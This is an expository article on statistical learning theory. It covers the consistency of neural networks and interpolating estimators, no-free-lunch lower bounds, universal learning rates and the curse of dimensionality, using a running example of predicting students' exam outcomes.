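The simulation doesn't test the theorem about the pruned network. For one measurement and p = 1, the theorem requires a width that grows faster than n²⁶, which is more than 10⁶⁷ when n = 400. The simulated network had 2,000 neurons per layer. The function in the simulation also has a jump, so it doesn't satisfy the smoothness assumption for any p. The theory led to a design that worked well in this example, but it doesn't explain why 2,000 neurons per layer were enough.

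The theorem also fixes how long training lasts, by requiring the step sizes to add up to about 1. When Kohler and colleagues varied this total with 100 observations, the error was 0.0095 at a total of 0.1, 0.0065 at 0.5 and 0.0086 at 1. They therefore set aside a fifth of the sample and chose the length of training by checking the error on it. As with the number of neighbours or the bandwidth, the theory doesn't give the best length of training for a particular sample.

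### Can a network fit the noise and still be consistent?

Large networks often fit every training observation exactly, including the noise. A predictor that does this is called interpolating. The one-nearest-neighbour method is interpolating and inconsistent, but some interpolating methods are consistent, which is called benign overfitting.

A simple example is a weighted average in which each past student gets the weight 1/(distance)ᵈ, where d is the number of measurements. If a new student has exactly the same hours as a past student, the past student's weight is infinite, so the estimate equals that student's outcome. At any other number of hours, the weight is spread over many students. With one measurement, there are about twice as many students between two and four hours away as between one and two hours away, but each has about half the weight, so each doubling of the distance contributes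 about the same total. With 1,000 students spread over 20 hours, there are about ten doublings between the nearest student and the farthest, and with a million there are about twenty. As the number of doublings grows, the share of the weight on the nearest few students goes to zero, and so does the share on distant ones, as Stone's first two conditions require.

The share of the weight on the last doubling, which covers the most distant students, goes to zero very slowly. It is about a tenth with 1,000 students, a twentieth with a million and a fortieth with a trillion. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved in 1998 that this estimate is weakly consistent whenever X has a density and the outcome is bounded. They also proved that it is not strongly consistent.

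*Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2023) shows that some infinitely wide and deep networks are consistent classifiers. As a network's width goes to infinity, gradient descent on it becomes equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel depends on the activation function. If the depth then goes to infinity as well, the resulting classifier copies the nearest neighbour, predicts the majority label everywhere, or takes a weighted vote with weights that become infinite at distance zero, depending on the activation function. The first two are inconsistent, but some of the weighted votes are consistent, and the paper constructs activation functions that produce them. These functions are easy to program but differ from ReLU and the logistic curve. The result is also specific to classification, since great depth often makes regression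 worse.

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*. They showed that gradient descent on a large enough network brings the sample error almost to its minimum, and that any method which does this can have a large true error. In their example, X takes n different values with equal probability, and Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever X is. The true average outcome is therefore zero for every value of X, and always predicting zero would estimate it without error.

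With n observations and n possible values, about 63 per cent of the values occur in the sample, most of them only once. At a value that occurs once, an interpolating method predicts 1 or −1, so its squared error is 1. At a value that occurs twice, it predicts the average of the two labels, and its expected squared error is one half. Averaged over all n values, the squared error is at least 0.48 in large samples. Kohler and Krzyżak prove a lower bound of 1/6, which also covers networks that only nearly interpolate.

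The two results are compatible because new observations fall in different places under their assumptions. We can think of an interpolating predictor as a sensible curve with a narrow spike at each training observation. If X has a density, a new student almost never has exactly the same hours as a student in the training data, and if the spikes are narrow enough, the new student's hours will usually fall outside all of them. In Kohler and Krzyżak's example, 63 per cent of new observations land exactly on a spike. They point out that a 2018 proof by Belkin, Alexander Rakhlin and Alexandre Tsybakov of optimal rates for an interpolating method assumes a density that is bounded above and below.

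Their example also changes with the sample size, with 100 possible values when n is 100 and 1,000 when n is 1,000. If the number of values stays at 100 and the sample grows to 10,000, each value occurs about 100 times. An interpolating method then predicts the average of about 100 labels at each value, and its squared error falls to about 0.01. Drews and Kohler cite the result as showing that the error of interpolating estimates does not converge to zero in general. The proof shows that no sample size makes the error small for all distributions at once, but it doesn't show that the method fails to converge under any single distribution.

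Ordinary networks that interpolate have a different problem when X has a density. Their spikes are too wide. Moritz Haas and colleagues showed in 2023 that infinitely wide ReLU networks that fit noisy outcomes exactly are inconsistent for regression when the number of measurements in X is fixed. Adding tiny, rapid fluctuations to the activation function makes the spikes narrow enough for consistency.

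Ko and Huo claim a stronger result for classification. They consider ReLU networks whose width or depth is at least n, and choose the weights, within a size limit, that minimise the logistic loss, a standard measure of classification error. According to their theorem, the resulting classifier labels every training observation correctly and is strongly universally consistent.

There are reasons for caution about this theorem. Ko and Huo remark that the only property of the loss they need is that its minimiser makes no mistakes on the sample. But a wide network with large enough weights can imitate the memorising classifier from the first section, which also makes no mistakes on the sample but predicts a fail for every new student. So a perfect fit can't be enough if the labels are noisy, and the theorem would have to depend on some other property of the minimiser. Ko and Huo also call their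 classifier computationally feasible because the logistic loss is convex. The loss is convex in the network's output but not in its weights, and their paper leaves out how to find the minimiser.

### The 1992 argument that consistency would not help

Writing during an earlier wave of enthusiasm for neural networks, Geman and colleagues accepted that networks could be consistent but argued that this was no reason to expect much from them. Nearest neighbours, kernels and trees are consistent too, and in their view we learn "all too little about how to solve difficult practical problems" from consistency.

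Their main example was recognizing handwritten characters in any style, size, position and lighting. A person can read them without error, so the Bayes risk is zero, and a consistent method would approach it with enough data. But the images vary in so many ways that no realistic training set would contain something close to every new image. A sufficiently large training set, they wrote, "exists only in theory". Where examples are missing, a general-purpose method has to extrapolate, and a consistency theorem does not guarantee that it will extrapolate correctly.

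Experiments on 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images of digits supported the argument. On images with a fifth of the pixels corrupted, the best networks had a mean squared error of about 2, which corresponds to roughly 40 per cent of digits misread. A network with four hidden neurons did best after about 100 training steps and then got worse, although its fit to the training images kept improving.

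On clean images, the best network and the best nearest-neighbour method did almost equally well when nearest neighbours were found by counting differing pixels. Geman and colleagues then changed the distance to measure how much one image must be distorted to match the other, so that two images that differ only by a shift have distance zero. This made the nearest-neighbour method significantly more accurate with the same training data. They concluded that a designer has to build the important regularities into a system, because learning them would take too many examples.

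They still saw a use for flexible methods in some problems. For example, they thought a network could predict loan defaults well, because lenders had many thousands of records with only about 20 variables each, and no good theory of default to use instead.

Geman and colleagues' forecast about recognition turned out to be wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using about 1.2 million labelled examples, and it was far more accurate than its competitors. It had about 60 million weights, or 50 for each photograph. Networks have since learned speech, translation and many other tasks from examples on a scale that Geman and colleagues thought impractical.

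Geman and colleagues' advice about built-in structure held up better. The 2012 network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters at every position in the image, so it didn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. In 2020 researchers at Google tested networks with much less image-specific structure built in. These were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but as good or better when trained on between 14 million and 300 million images. This is the trade-off Geman and colleagues described, except that large enough training sets turned out to be available.

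They were also too pessimistic about large networks. In their experiments the variance generally rose with the number of hidden neurons, as the theory of the time predicted. It dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden neurons, and they attributed this to incomplete training. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that, for many methods, the error rises as the model approaches the size at which it can fit every observation, then falls as the model grows further. Incomplete training may therefore not fully explain the dip seen in 1992.

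Consistency does not explain the success of neural networks. A nearest-neighbour vote on the raw pixels of the same photographs is universally consistent, but it is far less accurate. The two methods differ in how well they do with a million photographs, which is a question about finite samples.

### Do any of the theorems cover today's networks?

A typical network today uses ReLU or a similar activation function. People train all of its layers with Adam or a similar method, using a small random batch of observations at each step, and decide when to stop by watching the error on held-out data. They often start with a network already trained on other data.

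No universal consistency theorem discussed here applies to this procedure. The classical ones assume that training finds the best fit. The theorems of Drews, Kohler and Krzyżak analyse gradient descent, but with the logistic activation function, the whole sample at every step, a prescribed starting point and too many neurons to store. Other results describe the limit of infinitely wide networks, and in most of them, as in the gradient descent theorems, the inner weights barely move during training. The weights do move substantially in a different infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit. There are proofs that training in this limit reaches the lowest possible error, but they do not establish universal consistency for a finite network.

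Important questions remain open even for the specially designed networks. A complicated function is often a chain of simple ones, each with few inputs. Deep networks can in principle exploit this structure, and least-squares networks provably do. Kohler and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nobody knew whether gradient descent can do the same unless the size of the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with the sample size.

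A universally consistent method can still include a modern neural network. The method trains the network on part of the sample, fits a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with a suitably growing k on the same part, and keeps whichever makes fewer mistakes on the rest. If both parts grow with n, the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the nearest-neighbour classifier by at most an amount that goes to zero. The combined method is therefore universally consistent for any network and any training procedure, even if the network learns nothing.

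## Why does consistency guarantee nothing at a given sample size?

A teacher with four hundred past students can't tell from universal consistency whether four hundred is enough. The sample size at which the error comes close to the Bayes risk depends on the distribution, which the teacher doesn't know.

### "For each distribution" and "for all distributions"

We can write out what universal consistency promises:

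- For every distribution and every margin ε > 0, there is a sample size N such that the excess risk is below ε whenever n ≥ N.

The teacher would prefer a different promise:

- For every margin ε > 0, there is a sample size N such that, for every distribution, the excess risk is below ε whenever n ≥ N.

The sentences differ only in where "every distribution" appears. If it comes before N, each distribution can have its own N, and the guarantee is pointwise. If it comes after N, a single N has to work for all distributions, and the guarantee is uniform. With only ten possible distributions, the order wouldn't matter because the largest of the ten N's would work for all of them, but with infinitely many distributions there may be no largest N.

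Uniform guarantees do exist for restricted sets of distributions. Suppose that everyone who studies for at least some cut-off number of hours passes and everyone else fails. The teacher knows neither the cut-off nor how students' hours vary, but can predict a pass only for those who study at least as long as the past student who passed with the fewest hours. This method errs only if the new student passes with fewer hours than every past student who passed. With n past students, at most one of the n + 1 students, past and new, can have passed with fewer hours than all the others who passed, and the new student is no more likely to be that one than any other. The expected error is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 399 past students, it is at most 0.25%, wherever the cut-off lies.

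The proof depends on the assumption that a cut-off exists. Devroye (1982) showed in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* that no method has a useful uniform guarantee without an assumption of this kind.

### A thousand observations of a hundred thousand values

The textbook by Devroye and colleagues gives a short proof. Let X take the values 1, 2, …, K with equal probability, and give each value a fixed label, 0 or 1. Predictions made from the full list of labels would always be correct, so the Bayes risk is zero. A method without the list has only n observations to work from.

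Now suppose that K fair coin tosses determine the list before anyone collects the sample. If the new X differs from every X in the sample, the sample contains no information about its label, because the tosses are independent. Any prediction is then wrong with probability one half. A single observation differs from the new X with probability 1 − 1/K, and all n of them do with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. So, averaged over all possible lists,

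expected error ≥ ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so at least one list must give this method an expected error at least as large as the bound. With n = 1,000 and K = 100,000, the bound is 49.5 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. As K grows, the bound approaches one half, so for every method and every n, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk under which the expected error is as close to one half as we like.

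The argument applies to any method of turning a sample into predictions, including nearest neighbours and neural networks. The bound is still above 25 per cent when K is only one and a half times n. Devroye and colleagues note that even a hundred million observations cannot guarantee an error within 0.25 of the Bayes risk.

None of this contradicts universal consistency. One method stores every label in the sample and predicts by coin toss for any value that doesn't appear there. Its expected error equals the bound for every list. The table gives this error in per cent.

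| Number of values, K | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100,000 | 49.5 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 18.4 |

The error goes to zero along each row as the sample grows, so the method is consistent for every K. But at any fixed sample size, the error rises towards 50 per cent down the column, so no sample size is large enough for every K.

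A guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution has to cover distributions in which coin tosses decide who passes a course. Real courses don't work that way, and the theorem doesn't imply that such distributions are common. But a guarantee at n = 400 requires some reason to exclude them.

Limiting the class of possible classifiers is one way to exclude them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class, V, is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off can pass the student who studied less and fail the one who studied more. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, cite a 1994 result that a suitable method has expected error at most V/n under every distribution for which some member of the class never errs. If V is infinite, as it is for the class of all classifiers, the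 class can produce every list of labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, and the coin-tossing argument applies again. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, conclude that no non-trivial guarantee is then possible without assumptions about the distribution.

If no member of the class is perfect, a finite V still gives a uniform guarantee, but the error then approaches that of the best member at a rate of 1/√n. The guarantee covers the estimation error but not the approximation error.

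### A distribution that is slow forever

The bad distribution in this proof changes with n, because K has to grow when n does. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a weaker guarantee. Some method might have an excess risk of at most c/n under every distribution, with a constant c that depends on the distribution. The teacher wouldn't know c, but would know that ten times as much data shrinks the bound to a tenth.

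Even this is impossible. Take any sequence a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … of positive numbers that starts no higher than 1/16 and falls to zero, however slowly. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every method there is a single distribution, with zero Bayes risk, under which the expected error is at least aₙ at every n. If aₙ = 1/(16√n), then n times the expected error is at least √n/16, which grows without limit, so no constant c is large enough.

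The sequence can fall much more slowly than that. With aₙ = 1/(16(1 + log₁₀ n)), the lower bound is 1/32 at ten observations, 1/64 at a thousand, 1/128 at ten million and 1/256 at 10¹⁵.

Thomas Cover had proved an early version in 1968, for sequences such as 1/n^δ with δ as small as we like. Devroye extended it in 1982 to sequences that fall arbitrarily slowly, and to any Bayes risk between zero and one half. Both versions show only that the error exceeds the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes, so it could still be small in between. The later theorem rules this out because its bound holds at every sample size.

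Its proof again uses a random list of labels, but now X can be any whole number, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … that fall slowly. A sample of n contains at most n different values, so the values it misses have total probability at least pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …. Devroye and colleagues choose the probabilities so that this sum is at least 8aₙ for every n. Any method gets about half of the missed values wrong, which suggests an error of about 4aₙ.

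Luck could make the error smaller, so the proof also requires that no single missed value beyond the nth makes up more than 1/(32n) of the sum. The chance that the error is below 2aₙ is then at most e^(−2n). Over all n, these chances add up to less than 16 per cent. So with probability at least 84 per cent, over lists and samples together, the error is at least 2aₙ at every sample size at once. This probability is an average over lists, so for at least one list it must be 84 per cent or more. For that list, the expected error is at least 0.84 × 2aₙ, which is more than aₙ.

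Here too, the proof chooses the distribution after the method, so another method may do very well on the same distribution. Devroye and colleagues pose this as an exercise under the heading "There is no super-classifier", and we can solve it with the list we have just found. A second method predicts from that list until an observation contradicts it, then switches permanently to a nearest-neighbour vote with a growing number of neighbours. This method never errs on the distribution that is bad for the original one. On any other distribution, either the list is right with probability one or a contradiction eventually turns up, so the second method is also universally consistent.

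Cesa-Bianchi calls the slow-rate theorem "No Free Lunch" and points out that a method can still converge quickly under some distributions. The theorem only rules out any guaranteed speed without some knowledge of the distribution.

### Smooth curves can be just as bad

The problem remains even if we replace lists of arbitrary labels, which look artificial, with a smooth relationship. Devroye and colleagues give several such restrictions that fail to avoid it, also as an exercise.

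Suppose that students' hours are spread evenly from 0 to 20, as in the earlier example, and that the range is divided into 100,000 slots, each less than a second wide. A coin toss for each slot decides whether the pass probability there is practically 1 or practically 0, with a smooth ramp wherever neighbouring slots differ. This curve can have derivatives of every order. If the ramps are narrow enough, the Bayes risk is as close to zero as we like, although no longer exactly zero. With a thousand past students, nearly every new student falls in a slot that contains none of them.

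The curve is smooth in that its derivatives exist, but they are enormous, and the assumption doesn't limit their size. By contrast, the curve x/(5 + x) never rises by more than 20 percentage points per hour, and a teacher who knew such a limit in advance could obtain a uniform guarantee. The sample size needed for that guarantee depends heavily on how many variables are measured.

Assuming a simple shape doesn't help either. Suppose the teacher has two measurements per student and knows that the students who pass form a convex region, one without dents or holes. If the measurements are 100,000 points on a circle, any subset of them could be the students who pass, because the polygon with those points as its corners is convex and leaves out all the others. The labels on these points could therefore again be set by coin tosses.

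Assuming instead that more study never lowers the chance of passing gives a uniform bound on the excess risk, proportional to 1/√n, even with noisy outcomes. It does so even though it allows the curve to jump, which infinite differentiability rules out. The bound holds because the best classifier is then always a cut-off, and the class of cut-offs has VC dimension 1.

The teacher has to justify such an assumption with knowledge from outside the sample. Devroye and colleagues see little practical value in conditions on the pass probability when the data are the only source of information, because no one can tell from a sample whether a curve is twice differentiable. They conclude that "the Bayes error is too difficult a target to shoot at". That seems too pessimistic for a teacher, who knows things about studying that are not in the data, but someone with measurements of unfamiliar objects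 may have no such knowledge.

### More data can make the error rise

So far the error has at least gone down as the sample grew, however slowly. For many methods it can also go up.

Devroye and colleagues give an example for the one-nearest-neighbour method. One observation in ten lies exactly at zero and has label 1. The others are spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000 and have label 0. The Bayes risk is zero because position determines the label.

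With one observation in the sample, the method gives that observation's label to every new point. It errs if the new point's label is different, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Half of this probability comes from new points at zero and half from new points elsewhere.

A second observation makes the sample more likely to include a point at zero, so the error from new points at zero falls from 9 to 8.1 per cent. But a sample point at zero also causes errors when it is the closest one to a new point elsewhere. Zero is in the middle of the range, so it is closer to a random new point than a random sample point is in five cases out of eight. The error from new points elsewhere therefore rises from 9 to about 11 per cent, and the total rises from 18 to 19.1 per cent. The total is back to 18.0 per cent with three observations and falls to 16.4 per cent with four.

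Devroye and colleagues call a method "smart" if its expected error never rises as n grows, whatever the distribution. Ignoring the hours and predicting the more common outcome is one smart method, and a histogram with fixed cells is another, but neither is universally consistent. A consistent histogram has to divide its cells as n grows, and its expected error may jump when it does. Devroye and colleagues conjectured in 1996 that no universally consistent method is smart.

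Pestov (2022), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, proved the conjecture false. Pestov first explains why dividing a cell can do harm. In a cell where 5 per cent of the labels are 1, a majority vote of three observations picks the rare label about 0.7 per cent of the time, and the total error is 5.65 per cent. If the cell is divided in half and all the 1s are in the left half, they make up 10 per cent of the labels there. Even with three observations in each half, the vote on the left picks the rare label 2.8 per cent of the time, and the average error over the two halves rises to 6.12 per cent. Dividing the cell made a vote for 1 more likely, even though 0 was still the best prediction in both halves.

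Pestov's method therefore divides a cell only if the sample shows a sufficiently even mixture of labels in it. As n grows, a less even mixture is enough, so the method can eventually find any pattern. It uses one block of observations to test the cells and a separate block to vote on the labels. It changes its predictions only at widely spaced sample sizes, when both blocks are large enough.

A teacher who used Pestov's method would know that adding another student could not raise the expected error, but would not know how large that error was. The slow-rate theorem applies to this method as to any other, so the error can stay nearly level up to any sample size we choose.

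Error can also rise with sample size on real data. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained more than twenty methods on samples of increasing size from 265 classification data sets. About 14 per cent of the resulting curves were significantly "ill-behaved", meaning that the error rose at some point or that the gains from extra data did not shrink steadily. The error therefore rose significantly in at most 14 per cent of curves. Ill-behaved curves were rare for nearest neighbours (3.8 per cent) and random forests (3.0), but common for neural networks (27.9) and for linear discriminant analysis (37.7), a parametric method that separates the labels with a flat boundary. For a closely related classifier, theorists have proved that the error peaks when there are about as many observations as measurements per observation.

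Yan and colleagues also describe curves that rise and never recover. Universal consistency rules out a permanent rise but allows a temporary one of any length.

### The reply from universal learning theory

The theorems above concern the worst distribution for each method. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that uniform guarantees in particular are too pessimistic, because the worst distribution can change with the sample size, whereas a person who collects more data is still sampling from the same distribution. To observe the uniform rate in an experiment, one would have to measure the error for many distributions and keep only the worst at each n. They cite experiments from the early 1990s in which the error fell much faster than the uniform theory predicts.

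They therefore ask how fast the error falls under each fixed distribution. They start with a concept class, a set of classifiers, and assume that it contains classifiers with error as close to zero as we like. The class is learnable at rate R if some method has expected error at most C·R(cn) under every such distribution. The constants C and c can depend on the distribution, which makes the guarantee pointwise, but the rate R can't. Apart from trivial classes, only three optimal rates are possible:

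- The error falls exponentially, like e^(−n). This is the case for any finite class, such as cut-offs at whole hours from 0 to 20.
- The error falls like 1/n. This is the case for cut-offs at any real number.
- The error falls arbitrarily slowly. This is the case for the class of all classifiers.

For a finite class of classifiers, the exponential rate is easy to prove. A classifier that errs on a share ε of new students fits n past students perfectly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is the smallest positive error rate in the class, the chance that at least one imperfect classifier fits the whole sample is at most the number of classifiers times (1 − ε)ⁿ.

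A cut-off that can be any real number is harder to learn because there are always other cut-offs closer to the true one. Antos and Lugosi proved that if hours are spread evenly, every method has some fixed cut-off for which its expected error exceeds a value just under 1/(2n) at infinitely many n. The simple method from the start of this section has an error of at most 1/(n + 1), so it is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

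Whether a class has an exponential rate or a 1/n rate depends on whether questions about it can branch forever with every finite sequence of answers still possible. For example, we could ask whether a student who studies 10 hours passes, then ask about 5 or 15 hours depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. If the cut-off can be any real number, every sequence of answers remains possible however long this continues. If it must be a whole number of hours, only one cut-off is left after a few questions. An endless branching of this kind is called an infinite Littlestone tree, and the rate is exponential exactly when the class has none. Arbitrarily slow rates occur when the number of points in each question can also grow, with one in the first round, two in the second and so on, and every combination of answers is possible each time.

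This theory assumes that some classifier in the class is practically perfect. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops that assumption and measures error relative to the best classifier in the class. Finite classes keep the exponential rate, and infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree can get arbitrarily close to it. Classes that had the 1/n rate now have a rate faster than 1/√n, though no particular faster rate holds for every distribution. The remaining classes still have arbitrarily slow rates.

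These rates are for the best methods, and a natural method can do much worse. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) studies methods that choose any classifier in the class that fits the sample perfectly. It describes a class that the best method learns exponentially fast, but for which a bad choice among the perfect fits leads to arbitrarily slow learning. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes on noisy data can also lead to arbitrarily slow learning for some classes.

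Universal learning theory gives a better description of how the error falls in a single problem, but the teacher can't use it to find out whether four hundred students are enough. Even an error that falls exponentially can be very large at the sample size at hand. Antos and Lugosi give an example with infinite VC dimension, in which the label is 1 on some finite set of points and 0 everywhere else. A method that predicts 1 only at points that appear in the sample with label 1 learns exponentially fast under every distribution of this kind.

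The lists of random labels on K values belong to this class. If half of 100,000 values have label 1, the expected error of this method after n observations is ½ × 0.99999ⁿ. This error decreases exponentially, but it is still 49.5 per cent at 1,000 observations and falls below 1 per cent only after about 390,000.

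## How many observations are needed when they are spread thinly over many variables?

A known limit on how steeply outcomes can change with study hours gives a uniform guarantee, but the guarantee is useful only if the sample contains enough similar students. A sample usually contains enough of them when each student has one measurement, but with ten, two students who are close on one measurement are usually far apart on some of the others. A sample of ordinary size may then contain nobody who is close to a given student on all ten.

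### How wide is a neighbourhood?

Suppose the teacher has 1,000 past students and wants to average over the ten most similar ones, which is 1 per cent of the sample. If study hours are the only measurement and are spread evenly from 0 to 20, those ten students fall in a window about 0.2 hours wide.

Suppose the teacher takes ten measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 20, and every combination is equally common. A box that covers a share w of each scale contains a share w¹⁰ of the students. *Overview of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, explains that the box must therefore cover 0.01^(1/10), or 63 per cent, of every scale to contain 1 per cent of the students. On the scale for hours studied, that is 12.6 of the 20 hours, so a box centred on ten hours mixes students who study four hours with students who study sixteen.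 With 100 measurements, the box must cover 95.5 per cent of every scale.

Averaging over fewer students hardly helps. In ten dimensions, a box that contains one student in a thousand still covers half of every scale, and a box that covers only a tenth of every scale contains one student in ten billion.

The nearest past student is also far away. A chapter of Gregory's course notes, *The curse of dimensionality*, gives a lower bound on the average distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour. With ten scales, each of length 1, the bound is 0.41 for a thousand observations and 0.21 for a million. Multiplying the data by a thousand only halves the bound, whereas with one scale it would divide the bound by a thousand.

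Most points also lie near the edge of the data. Hastie and colleagues consider 500 points drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional ball. The median distance from the centre to the nearest point is 52 per cent of the radius, and most points are closer to the boundary than to any other point. Prediction therefore usually means extrapolating from the sample rather than interpolating within it.

In a 1956 report, Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, used the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" for the difficulties of problems with many variables, according to Queen's University's *The Curse of Dimensionality*.

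### Stone's rate

How much this costs depends on the smoothness p of the unknown function. A function has smoothness 1 if its value changes by at most some constant C per unit of distance, and smoothness 2 if the same is true of its slopes. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible rate for such functions. With d measurements, the expected squared error falls like

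n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

This is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for all functions with the given p and C.

We can see where the rate comes from by balancing bias against variance. Suppose a method predicts by averaging past outcomes in a cube of side h. For p = 1, the function changes by at most an amount proportional to h within the cube, so the squared bias is at most proportional to h². For smoother functions, a method that fits a small polynomial in the cube can bring the squared bias down to h²ᵖ. The cube contains about nhᵈ observations, so the variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ). Apart from constants, the squared error is

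h²ᵖ + 1/(nhᵈ).

A smaller cube lowers the first term and raises the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), and substituting this value gives Stone's rate. Gregory (2025), in *STAT 824 Lec 03 slides*, balances the same two terms for density estimation.

A version of the coin-tossing argument from the previous section shows why no other method can do better. Divide the space into cubes of side h and put a small bump in each one, pointing up or down according to a coin toss. The smoothness assumption limits the height of a bump to about hᵖ. The average of the nhᵈ outcomes in a cube has a typical error of about 1/√(nhᵈ). If the bumps are smaller than that, no method can reliably determine which way they point, so every method has an error of about the height of a bump. The largest cubes whose bumps are this small again have a side of about n^(−1/(2p+d)).

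Stone's rate implies that halving the squared error takes 2^(1 + d/(2p)) times as much data. With a correct parametric model, the squared error is proportional to 1/n, so halving it takes twice as much data, regardless of d.

| Measurements | Share of each scale needed to hold 1% of the data | Data needed to halve the error, p = 1 | p = 2 | Correct parametric model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 2 times |
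| 10 | 63% | 64 times | 11 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 95.5% | 2⁵¹ times, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ | 67 million times | 2 times |

The parametric model also needs more observations as variables are added, but the number grows in proportion to d rather than exponentially. In a correct linear model, the error is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by n, so a hundred coefficients need about a hundred times as much data as one for the same error.

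Extra smoothness can offset extra measurements, because the rate depends only on the ratio d/p. A function of ten measurements with smoothness 10 can be estimated at the same rate as a function of one measurement with smoothness 1. To use this, a teacher would have to know a limit on tenth derivatives, and it is hard to imagine how they would know it.

Classification has the same problem. Cesa-Bianchi gives n^(−1/(d+1)) as the typical rate for the excess risk when the pass probability has smoothness 1. With ten measurements (d = 10), halving the excess risk takes about 2,000 times as much data. For a parametric class the rate is 1/√n, so halving the excess risk over the best classifier in the class takes four times as much data.

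An estimator's error can be small even if it converges slowly. If exam marks hardly depend on any of the hundred measurements, predicting the average mark for everyone is already accurate, and the teacher would gain little from halving the remaining error.

### Silverman's table

The rate leaves out a constant, so we cannot use it to work out how many observations are enough. Bernard Silverman calculated sample sizes for one problem in a 1986 book, and Larry Wasserman reproduces them in *Density Estimation*, a chapter of a textbook on non-parametric statistics. The problem is to estimate the height of a normal density (the bell-shaped curve, or its equivalent in several dimensions) at its centre, using a kernel method with the best bandwidth. The mean squared error must be below a tenth of the squared true height.

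Stone had already shown in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980) that densities have the same optimal rate as regression functions. For an ordinary kernel, which benefits from smoothness only up to p = 2, the rate is n^(−4/(4+d)). The last column of the table starts from Silverman's four observations in one dimension and applies only this rate, as though the constant were the same in every dimension.

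| Dimensions | Observations needed (Silverman) | Predicted from the rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 5 |
| 3 | 67 | 7 |
| 4 | 223 | 9 |
| 5 | 768 | 12 |
| 6 | 2,790 | 16 |
| 7 | 10,700 | 21 |
| 8 | 43,700 | 28 |
| 9 | 187,000 | 37 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 49 |

Silverman's figures are correct. If the kernel is also normal, smoothing turns a normal density with variance 1 into one with variance s = 1 + h², and the error has an exact formula. Relative to the squared true height, it is

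(1 − s^(−d/2))² + [(s² − 1)^(−d/2) − s^(−d)]/n,

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Choosing the best h for each n reproduces all ten sample sizes to the precision given.

A relative squared error of 0.1 is not a demanding target, since it allows a typical error of about 32 per cent of the true height. In ten dimensions, with 842,000 observations, the estimate is 28 per cent too low on average even with the best bandwidth. Someone who knew the density was normal, and had to estimate only its 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, would reach the same accuracy with fewer than 200 observations.

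The last column is wrong by a factor of about 17,000 in ten dimensions because the constant grows quickly with d, and because four observations are far too few for a limiting rate to apply. Gregory's notes also leave out the constants. In those notes, the required sample grows from 100 observations in one dimension to 63,096 in eight, a factor of about 630. In Silverman's table, it grows by a factor of about 11,000 over the same range.

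Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that the required samples are substantially smaller if the criterion is absolute instead of squared error, and gave an example of a kernel estimate in ten dimensions. They also suggested that the curse of dimensionality is as much a matter of "lack of full rank" as of sparse data. Measurements on real objects often nearly determine one another, so the observations do not fill the space. This makes the density hard to estimate, because it is extremely high in a few places and practically zero elsewhere, but it can make prediction much easier.

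### Assumptions that lower the effective dimension

Since Stone's rate is optimal for smooth functions in general, a method can beat it only by assuming something more.

The effects of the measurements may add up. In an additive model, an exam mark is the sum of one curve for study hours, one for sleep, one for travel time and so on. The squared error then falls like n^(−2p/(2p+1)), the one-dimensional rate, for any number of measurements. To estimate the study curve, the teacher can subtract the current estimates of the other effects from each mark and average the results over all students with similar study hours, however different they are in other ways. The teacher then does the same for each of the other curves. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) cites a 2007 result by Joel Horowitz and Enno Mammen that extends this rate to generalised additive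 models, which pass the sum through another curve.

An additive model is wrong if study helps only students who sleep enough, and more data will not correct the error. Hastie and colleagues describe such assumptions as "often unrealistic". A weaker assumption allows the measurements to interact in small groups, and the exponent then depends on the size of the largest group.

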